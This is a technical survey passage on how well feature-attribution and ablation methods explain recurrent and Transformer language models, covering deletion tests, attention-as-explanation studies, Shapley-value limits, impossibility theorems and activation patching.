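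| Method | Spliced posts (%) | Planted pairs (%) | Subtraction (%) | Subject of verb (%) | Agreement in language model (%) | Word removal (scaled) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 25 | 52 | – | 63 | – | 35 |
| Gradient times input | 59 | 73 | 98 | 73 | 30 | 66 |
| Integrated gradients | 60 | 82 | – | 78 | 89 | – |
| SmoothGrad | – | – | – | – | 95 | – |
| Zeroing one word | 60 | – | 25 | 86 | – | 100 |
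| Deleting one word | 54 | – | – | 79 | – | – |
| Contextual decomposition | – | – | 49 | – | – | 92 |
| Relevance propagation | 79 | – | 99 | 86 | – | 97 |
| Fitted linear model | 83 | 78 | – | 67 | – | – |

Relevance propagation with the signal-only rule has the best record, at or near the top in all four columns where it appears. Two come from the group that developed the rule, but the other two come from Poerner and colleagues, who were promoting their own method. The planted-word and language-model tests did not include it.

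Some of the disagreement comes from differences between tasks. A fitted linear model does well when a few words or a short phrase reveal the answer, as in topic classification, but the version based on short fragments does badly when the answer depends on a distant word.

Differences between the two grammar tests and their networks could explain why gradient times input scored 73% on one and 30% on the other. In about two thirds of the Wikipedia sentences, the subject stands right before the verb, so a bias towards recent words does little harm. The constructed sentences Ding and Koehn chose always have a noun of the other grammatical number between the subject and the verb. Their network is also much larger, and they found that such results don't carry over reliably between network sizes. When they removed one layer from the quasi-recurrent model, the pass rate of integrated gradients on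 these sentences rose from 80% to 98%.

The ranking of methods can reverse when the architecture changes. On planted pairs in BERT, gradient length had an average precision of 97% and gradient times input only 44%. In the LSTM, gradient length had 52% and gradient times input had 73%. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's residual connections, which carry information around each layer, make its gradients less noisy. Results also differ between recurrent networks. Gradient times input found the right topic in 79% of spliced posts for the GRU but in 59% for the LSTM. Poerner and colleagues think the GRU may be easier to approximate because its states stay between −1 and 1, where its activation functions are nearly linear.

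### Deletion tests favour deletion methods

For the removal test, Arras and colleagues used the bidirectional LSTM that Li and colleagues had trained on film reviews. They deleted up to three words from each correctly classified sentence, starting with the highest-scoring, and measured the fall in accuracy. They rescaled the results so that deleting random words scores 0 and deleting the words ranked highest by zeroing scores 100.

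Zeroing serves as the upper reference because it computes its scores in much the same way as the test evaluates them. Its score of 100 therefore doesn't show that it explains the network best, and on subtraction it was the least accurate method in the table. The test is more informative about methods that don't work by removing words. Relevance propagation reached 97 and contextual decomposition 92, which is good evidence that they identify words whose removal matters.

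Small details of how a score is computed can also affect the results. In a second version of the test, Arras and colleagues tried to correct misclassified sentences by deleting the words that counted most against the right label. Zeroing scored 100 again when they measured the change in the label's probability, but only 50 when they measured the change in its raw score. Relevance propagation scored 49. A classification is correct when the right label scores higher than the others, and only the probability takes the other labels into account.

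The same circularity affects current work on Transformer language models. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark tests rankings of a model's internal parts. It keeps the highest-ranked parts, gives the others the values they have on a different prompt, and measures how strongly the model still prefers the answer to the original prompt. *Matryoshka attribution* trains its ranking using the same kind of replacement, with that preference as its goal. On the benchmark, it scored 5.6 on average, while the runner-up scored 1.95.

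Matryoshka's training can legitimately find parts that preserve a preference, but a higher score does not mean a more faithful account of the model. The intact model scores 1, so a score of 5.6 means that the partly replaced model typically shows the preference several times more strongly. The paper acknowledges that the metric's unbounded values are a flaw, and that a random ranking scores about 0.25 simply because the metric includes cases where half or more of the model is intact. It therefore adds a measure that counts how often the model prefers the right answer and gives more weight to small sets of parts.

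### What stands in for the removed word

The ranking of methods also depends on what each method puts in place of a word. On planted pairs, integrated gradients averaged 82% with zero embeddings as the baseline, ahead of the fitted linear model at 78%. With the embedding for unknown words as the baseline, integrated gradients averaged 76% and fell behind the linear model. The change was largest for toxic comments with a context word, where precision fell from 95% to 71%.

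Zeroing a word scored 86% on the verb test, the same as relevance propagation, while deleting it scored 79%. Poerner and colleagues suspect that deletion disturbs the sentence structure more than zeroing does. Zeroing seven neighbouring words instead of one raised accuracy on spliced posts from 60% to 74%, but lowered it on the verb test from 86% to 63%. Evidence about a topic is often spread over several words, but whether a verb is singular or plural usually depends on one noun. A window of seven words makes that noun harder to pick out.

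### Removing words and retraining

A network may react to a text with missing words because it was not trained on such text. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, control for this by retraining. They replace the top-ranked 10% of words in every text with a mask symbol, train a new network on the masked data, and measure its performance. If the ranking is good, the new network should do worse than one trained with the same share of words masked at random.

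If they stopped there, redundant words would make the test unreliable. In "The movie is great. I really liked it", a network trained without "great" can still use "liked". They therefore calculate new scores from each retrained network, mask another 10% of the words, and repeat until every word is masked.

Madsen and colleagues applied this test to a bidirectional LSTM with attention and to RoBERTa, a Transformer, on eight datasets. Their summary score is 0 if a ranking is no better than random and 100 if masking the highest-ranked words immediately hurts performance as much as masking every word. For the LSTM on short film reviews, integrated gradients scored 38, gradient times input 28, attention weights 16 and gradient length 8. On SNLI, where the network judges how two sentences are related, attention scored 37 and gradient length 19, while integrated gradients scored −14 and gradient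 times input −11, both worse than random. For RoBERTa on SNLI, integrated gradients scored highest, at 57. They conclude that no single method can be recommended for every model and task.

Because the networks are retrained on masked text, a fall in performance reflects lost information rather than unfamiliar mask symbols. But the test no longer concerns the network that produced the original scores. As with the GloVe dimensions, a new network may do well without something the original relied on, for example by using "great" when "liked" is masked. The test measures whether the ranked words contain information that networks of this kind can learn to use, so a ranking calculated from word statistics alone, without any network, might do well on it. Madsen and colleagues accept that their results describe an architecture on a task, not one trained network.

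The masking can also leak the label. The scores are computed for the correct label, so "bad" tends to get a high score in negative reviews and is masked there. A retrained network can learn that a review still containing "bad" is probably positive, which makes the scoring method look less faithful than it is.

*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* keeps the repeated masking but replaces the retraining at each step with a single round of fine-tuning on masked text. It also checks at each step that the masked input still resembles the training data. The test therefore evaluates a single network again, though that network has had special training and is a Transformer rather than a recurrent network.

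### Attention weights in recurrent classifiers

Many recurrent classifiers of the late 2010s had an attention layer over their hidden states. The layer gives each state a weight, with the weights adding up to one, and the classifier bases its prediction on the weighted average. Researchers often displayed the weights as a map of important words. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether that use of the weights was justified, mainly with bidirectional LSTMs.

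Jain and Wallace compared an LSTM's attention weights with gradients and with the effect of leaving out each word, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. On film reviews, the correlation with gradients was about 0.4 and the correlation with leaving words out was between 0.30 and 0.34. On newsgroup posts about baseball and hockey, both were below 0.15. Gradients and leave-one-out scores usually correlated more strongly with each other than with attention. When they replaced the LSTM with a network that processes each word separately, the correlation between attention and gradients on film reviews rose to between 0.65 and 0.69.

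This contrast may arise because an LSTM's hidden state at "waste" also contains information from other words in the review. A large weight on that state therefore need not mean that "waste" itself was important.

Jain and Wallace also changed the attention weights while leaving the rest of the network alone. Shuffling the weights often barely affected the prediction. For many texts, they could construct very different weights that moved the output by no more than 0.01. In one negative review, most of the attention fell on "waste", but weights that favoured "was" gave the same prediction. They argue that the two words cannot both be responsible. The main exception was detecting diabetes in medical records, where a few words strongly indicate a positive diagnosis and changing the attention did change the output.

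Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the correlation results but not the argument from alternative weights. The network learned its attention weights together with its other parts, but Jain and Wallace bypassed that learned mechanism by choosing new weights separately for each text. A long review has well over a hundred attention weights that combine into a single output, so many different sets of weights will give the same output. In their view, this shows that other explanations are possible but doesn't show that the network's own weights are meaningless.

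They also found that attention was hardly necessary for some of the tasks. When they gave every hidden state the same weight and retrained, F1, a measure of classification accuracy, fell only from 0.942 to 0.934 on the sports posts and from 0.831 to 0.822 on short film reviews. It fell further on the diabetes records, from 0.775 to 0.706. If a network hardly needs attention, shuffling its attention weights will change its predictions little.

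"Attention is not not Explanation" tests whether an LSTM's attention weights contain useful information by transferring them to a simple network that reads each word without its context. On diabetes records, this network scored 0.404 with equal weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself and 0.753 with the LSTM's weights. The paper also trains LSTMs to reproduce the original predictions with different attention weights. In the simple network, these weights scored only 0.503 on the diabetes records and also did badly on film reviews, but they matched the original weights on anemia records.

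The transfer test is good evidence that learned attention is not arbitrary. It shows that the weights help another network choose words, but not that the original LSTM relied on those words. The correlations can't show this either, because gradients and leave-one-out scores are not ground truth, as Jain and Wallace acknowledge. The retraining results of Madsen and colleagues are more favourable to attention, which was among the best methods for the LSTM on most datasets. However, those results describe the architecture and task.

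Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, ask why anyone who wants faithful scores for input words should prefer attention to methods designed for that purpose. Their case is stronger for recurrent networks because hidden states mix information from different words. The argument also applies to hybrid language models such as Qwen3.5, where the recurrent layers below an attention layer have already added information from earlier words to each position.

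## What an importance score implies about mechanism

Suppose a network's output is either 0 or 1 and depends on only two words. In "these boys", either word might be enough to mark the plural, so the output is 1 if at least one is present. In "not bad", the network might need both words to detect praise, so the output is 1 only if both are present.

Removing either word from "these boys" leaves the output unchanged, so both words score 0. Removing either word from "not bad" lowers the output from 1 to 0, so each word scores 1. These two scores add up to 2, although removing both words lowers the output by only 1. If the scores instead measure the effect of adding one word to an empty text, each word in "these boys" scores 1 and each word in "not bad" scores 0.

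| Measure | "these boys" (either word is enough) | "not bad" (both are needed) |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of removing one word | 0 | 1 |
| Effect of adding one word to an empty text | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value of each word | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Interaction | −1 | 1 |

The Shapley value averages each word's contribution over both orders of adding the words. In "these boys", whichever word is added first contributes 1 and the other contributes 0. In "not bad", the word added second contributes 1. Each word averages 0.5 in both cases, so the scores now add up to the total effect but no longer distinguish the two networks.

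A different averaging formula would not help. Covert and colleagues list efficiency and symmetry among the properties of Shapley values. Efficiency means that the scores add up to the total effect, and symmetry means that interchangeable features get equal scores. The two words are interchangeable in both networks and the total effect is 1, so any method with both properties must give each word 0.5.

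Removing words in pairs distinguishes words that can replace each other from words that work together. The interaction in the last row is the output with both words, minus the outputs with each word alone, plus the output with neither. It is negative when the words can replace each other and positive when they work together. Testing every pair means testing 190 pairs of words in a 20-word sentence, or 844,350 pairs of units in an LSTM with 1,300 units.

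Even removing words in pairs can miss redundancy. If any one of the words in "these two boys" is enough to mark the plural, removing two of them still changes nothing, and every interaction calculated from such removals is zero. Ruling out all such cases requires testing every subset, which takes about a million runs for 20 words and about 10³⁹¹ for 1,300 units. Researchers can estimate Shapley values from a sample of subsets, but the sample may not include the one combination whose removal changes the result.

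### The meaning of absence

Sarpong and Commey distinguish three substitutes for a missing word: a fixed reference, a replacement drawn independently of the remaining words, and a replacement that fits them.

Suppose half of all phrases are like "these boys" and half are like "this boy". A network outputs 1 if the noun is plural and 0 otherwise, ignoring the word before it. If we replace a removed word without regard to the other word, the Shapley values for "these boys" are 0.5 for "boys" and 0 for "these". If the replacement must agree in number with the other word, each word gets 0.25, because "these" alone guarantees that the noun is plural.

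Covert and colleagues favour replacements that fit the surrounding words, arguing that only this approach is consistent with the axioms of probability. The approach measures how much information a word provides about the output, but in this example it credits a word that the network never uses. Independent replacements are better evidence about mechanism, but they require running the network on phrases like "these boy".

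### Impossibility theorems

Scores that add up to a total can also be a poor guide to how the output responds to a change in one input. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* for all methods that satisfy completeness and linearity. Completeness means that the scores add up to the difference between the output and a baseline output. Linearity means that if a model adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values, have both properties.

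With a single input, completeness alone determines the importance score. Suppose the baseline is 0 and the actual input is 1. One model outputs half its input. Another model's output rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls to 0.5 as the input reaches 1. Both outputs change from 0 to 0.5 between the baseline and the actual input, so the input's score is 0.5 in both models. But a small increase in the input from 1 raises the first model's output and lowers the second's.

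The general theorem assumes that the input can vary continuously around its actual value, with a baseline that includes values outside the range under study. It also assumes that the class of models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with a two-piece linear function outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet this second condition. Under these assumptions, Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any behaviour inside the range and any score, some model has both. If a test based on the score is right at least 80% of the time for every model whose output rises, it is right at most 20% of the time for some model whose output falls.

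Such models could be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also analysed a very simple family of curves. They found that the sign of the score disagrees with the direction of the response in 25–50% of cases. In their experiments with neural networks, which used five tabular datasets and three image datasets but no text, SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing on almost every task. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but not on the images.

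The theorem does not rule out several approaches. Gradients correctly identify the effect of a small enough change, and all these methods work for linear models. A researcher can also run the model on many altered inputs. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to detect whether changing a feature by 5% moves the output by more than 1%, with a detection rate above 90% and no false alarms. This assumes that the output never changes faster than the input. *Matryoshka attribution* avoids the theorem's limits because it learns an ordering of parts, so its scores don't need to add up to a particular total, and because it optimises the task of interest directly.

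The theorem that Bilodeau and colleagues prove is narrower than Sarpong and Commey suggest when they cite it as proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. It doesn't cover removing one word at a time, because that method is not complete. It does apply to integrated gradients for embedding dimensions, which vary continuously. A word that can only be present or absent doesn't meet the theorem's assumptions, but the two-word example has the same problem, because a Shapley value of 0.5 is compatible with a removal effect of either 0 or 1.

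*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scoring features separately can fail for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, but that scoring them in groups can work. Removing "these boys" as a group has an effect of 1 in both kinds of network. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when equally good models rely on different correlated features, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stay the same across models and order every pair of features. Averaging scores over many trained models makes them stable but leaves correlated features tied, so the average describes neither a network that relies on "these" nor one that relies on "boys".

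### Identical scores for different mechanisms

Even a complete table of a network's outputs for every subset of words would not show which mechanism the network uses. One network could recognise "not bad" by multiplying two signals in a gate, and another by adding them and checking whether the sum exceeds a threshold. If the two networks always produce the same outputs, removing any word has the same effect in both.

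Researchers often consider implementation invariance, the requirement that models with identical outputs get identical scores, a virtue. Sarpong and Commey list it among the properties by which they compare methods. The requirement makes sense for questions about how the output depends on the input. However, word scores from a method that satisfies it cannot distinguish two networks with identical outputs, so a claim about mechanism requires evidence from inside the network.

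### Four claims about a part of a network

Experiments on internal parts can support claims of very different strength.

| Claim | Supporting evidence |
|---|---|
| The output depends on the part | Changing the part changes the output |
| The part is necessary | The behaviour fails when the part loses its normal value and the rest of the network runs as usual |
| The part is sufficient | Restoring only this part brings the behaviour back in a run that otherwise lacks it |
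| The part performs a named step | Setting the part to a chosen value produces the output that the step predicts, with little effect on anything else |

Zeroing a unit can support the claim that a behaviour depends on it. If zeroing breaks the behaviour, it also supports the claim that the unit is necessary, but only for the sentences tested and with the rest of the network intact. For example, the LSTM's plural unit is necessary in "the boys near the car" but not in "the boys". A necessary set of components is also not always the mechanism's only location, as the two sets of heads in Mamba-2 suggest.

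Necessity and sufficiency are independent. If either of two units can store the plural on its own, both are sufficient and neither is necessary. If the network needs both units, each is necessary and neither is sufficient.

### Swapping in an activation from another run

Researchers usually test sufficiency by copying an internal value from one run into another, a technique called activation patching. For example, a researcher could run a network on "the boys near the car", save a unit's value just before the verb, and insert it at the same point in a run on "the boy near the car". If the network now prefers "greet" to "greets", the plural value was sufficient to change the choice. Copying the singular value into the plural sentence tests whether the plural value was necessary.

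Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain why swapping a value measures something narrower than zeroing it. When a model completes "The Colosseum is in", its internal values reflect the landmark, the language and the fact that a place name should follow. Zeroing a part removes all the information it carries. Inserting its value from "The Louvre is in" changes only what differs between the two prompts, so the experiment can find the parts that identify the landmark but not those that signal that a place name should follow. In the agreement example, a unit that signals an upcoming verb would have much the same value in both runs, so swapping it would have little effect even if the network needed it.

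Replacing a value with one from a run on another prompt answers a narrower question than setting it to zero, but often a better one. Because the replacement comes from a real run, it is also usually closer than zero to the values the network normally produces. However, the result applies only to the difference between the chosen prompts.

Showing that part of a model is sufficient for a behaviour can be trivial if the part is large. An LSTM's later predictions depend on earlier words only through its outputs and memory cells, so copying all of these just before the verb must change the prediction. Restoring even a small part can be enough to recover a behaviour, because the restored value already reflects the computation of earlier parts. Heimersheim and Nanda give an invented example in which restoring one late neuron is enough to make a model complete "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", although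 the model also needs an earlier attention head to supply that neuron with "Nobel".

### Why swapping and zeroing disagree

In *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, Khemais (2026) proves that when the parts' contributions add up, the effect of zeroing a part does not limit the effect of swapping in its value from another input, or vice versa. Suppose two units each contribute 1 after a plural subject and −0.5 after a singular one, and the network chooses the plural verb when the sum is positive. After a singular subject, the sum is −1. Swapping the plural value into one unit raises the sum to 0.5 and changes the verb. Zeroing that unit raises it only to −0.5, so the verb stays singular. The swap changes the sum by the difference between the unit's two values, while zeroing only removes its current value.

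Real networks are not fully additive. In small Transformers, Khemais found that the additive model predicted an ablation's effect less well when the parts interacted more strongly (rank correlation −0.83 over 39 ablations). Gated recurrent networks may well be even less additive, because gates multiply signals.

Interactions also affect the results of swaps. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that the effects of swapping in the two directions differ by an interaction term. This term has the same formula as the interaction between two words, but with the part under study replacing one word and everything that affects the output without passing through that part replacing the other. When the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the two directions ranked attention heads almost identically, with a correlation of 0.996.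 With less similar prompts, the correlation fell as low as 0.10. These results are for Transformers, but they support using closely matched sentences in agreement experiments.

The effects of replacing the values of single attention heads may not predict the effect of replacing those of a group. In a task where GPT-2 small has to name the person who received an object, replacing the values of all 144 heads did less damage than replacing those of the 26 heads in the known circuit.

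*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) places zeroing and swapping on one scale. A part's actual value is at +1, its value on a matched prompt with the opposite answer is at −1, and the midpoint is at 0. Where zeroing puts a part depends on its values on the two prompts. If a unit's value is −0.9 after a plural subject and −0.1 after a singular one, zeroing it in a plural sentence puts it at −1.25, slightly beyond a full swap. If another unit's values are 5 after a plural subject and 4 after a singular one, zeroing it in the same sentence puts it at −9. Comparing the damage from zeroing these two units is therefore not a fair way to compare how much each contributes to agreement.

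The scale also helps explain why networks often seem to repair themselves after an ablation. Ahmad and colleagues studied how four Transformers judge statements true or false. They gradually changed the one or two neurons that accounted for more than half of the effect and measured the contributions of 81 later neurons and directions. For 68 of these, the contribution changed roughly linearly with the size of the intervention, and 52 of the 68 worked against the main neurons. This opposition was present before the ablation and faded as the main signal weakened. A behaviour can therefore survive an ablation without the network having switched on a backup.

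*Beyond Importance* (2026) compares the damage from zeroing a component with the damage from swapping in the wrong content. It treats greater damage from swapping as evidence that the component carries specific content. The component may provide more general support if zeroing does more damage. One component changed roles between tasks, so these labels describe what a component does in a particular experiment.

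### Evidence for a named step

A swap may succeed through a mechanism that the network does not normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes how this can happen when researchers swap along a direction that mixes several units. Suppose one unit is 1 after plural subjects and −1 after singular ones, but has no effect on the verb. A second unit can affect the verb but is always 0 in ordinary runs, so neither unit normally influences the verb. Swapping the plural value into a singular run along the diagonal between them changes their values from (−1, 0) to (0, 1), and the second unit now favours the plural verb. Swapping either unit alone would have no effect, which would expose the problem.

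A claim that a model uses a particular step should also predict a specific result of changing that step. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) tests candidate steps in a Transformer by swapping in information from an example with a different answer, then checking whether the output matches the original answer or the other example's answer. This test is stricter than checking whether accuracy falls, because many kinds of damage lower accuracy but few produce the other example's answer.

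An ablation effect must also be specific to support a claim about mechanism. Hardy and Padó (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, looked for features that detect ungrammatical sentences in six Transformers. Removing such a detector should make ungrammatical sentences more probable, leave grammatical ones nearly unchanged, and affect the ungrammatical ones more. They tested 13 kinds of grammatical violation in each model, with random features as a control. The ablation significantly raised the probability of ungrammatical sentences in 59 of the 78 cases, but only one case met all three conditions with significant results. If they had tested only the first condition, most of the 59 would have looked like evidence for a grammar detector.

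Hardy and Padó point out that their method may have missed the right features. Their features came from sparse autoencoders, which approximate the model's internal values. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) argue that names based on such an approximation are only as trustworthy as the approximation itself. They compared the 20 most active features before and after replacing one word with a synonym, measuring overlap from 0 (no shared features) to 1 (identical sets). Across five model families, they found synonyms that reduced the overlap to between 0.37 and 0.79, averaged over layers.

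Some of this change may be real, since 21% of these small changes also altered the underlying model's next-word prediction. Ladner and Althoff then trained a stand-in for one layer of GPT-2 whose guaranteed error limit was about 90% lower than before. Even so, they could prove that only two or three of the 20 features would stay among the most active. Their critique does not affect the case for the LSTM's plural unit, which rests on ablations and recordings of the original network.

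### Modest uses of importance scores

Despite these arguments, a removal score is still a valid measure of the effect of removing a word. Covert and colleagues compare removal-based methods to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which looks for causes by comparing cases that differ in one factor. If deleting "boys" lowers the probability of "greet" from 0.6 to 0.2, the model's prediction depends on "boys" in that sentence. Knowing this can be enough to find a misleading word in a film review or to check whether a classifier uses a word it should ignore. For such questions, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task precisely and testing it directly.

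A high score is also a good reason to examine a unit more closely, as in the search for the LSTM's number units. A unit with a low score may still matter, though, because other units may compensate for its loss.
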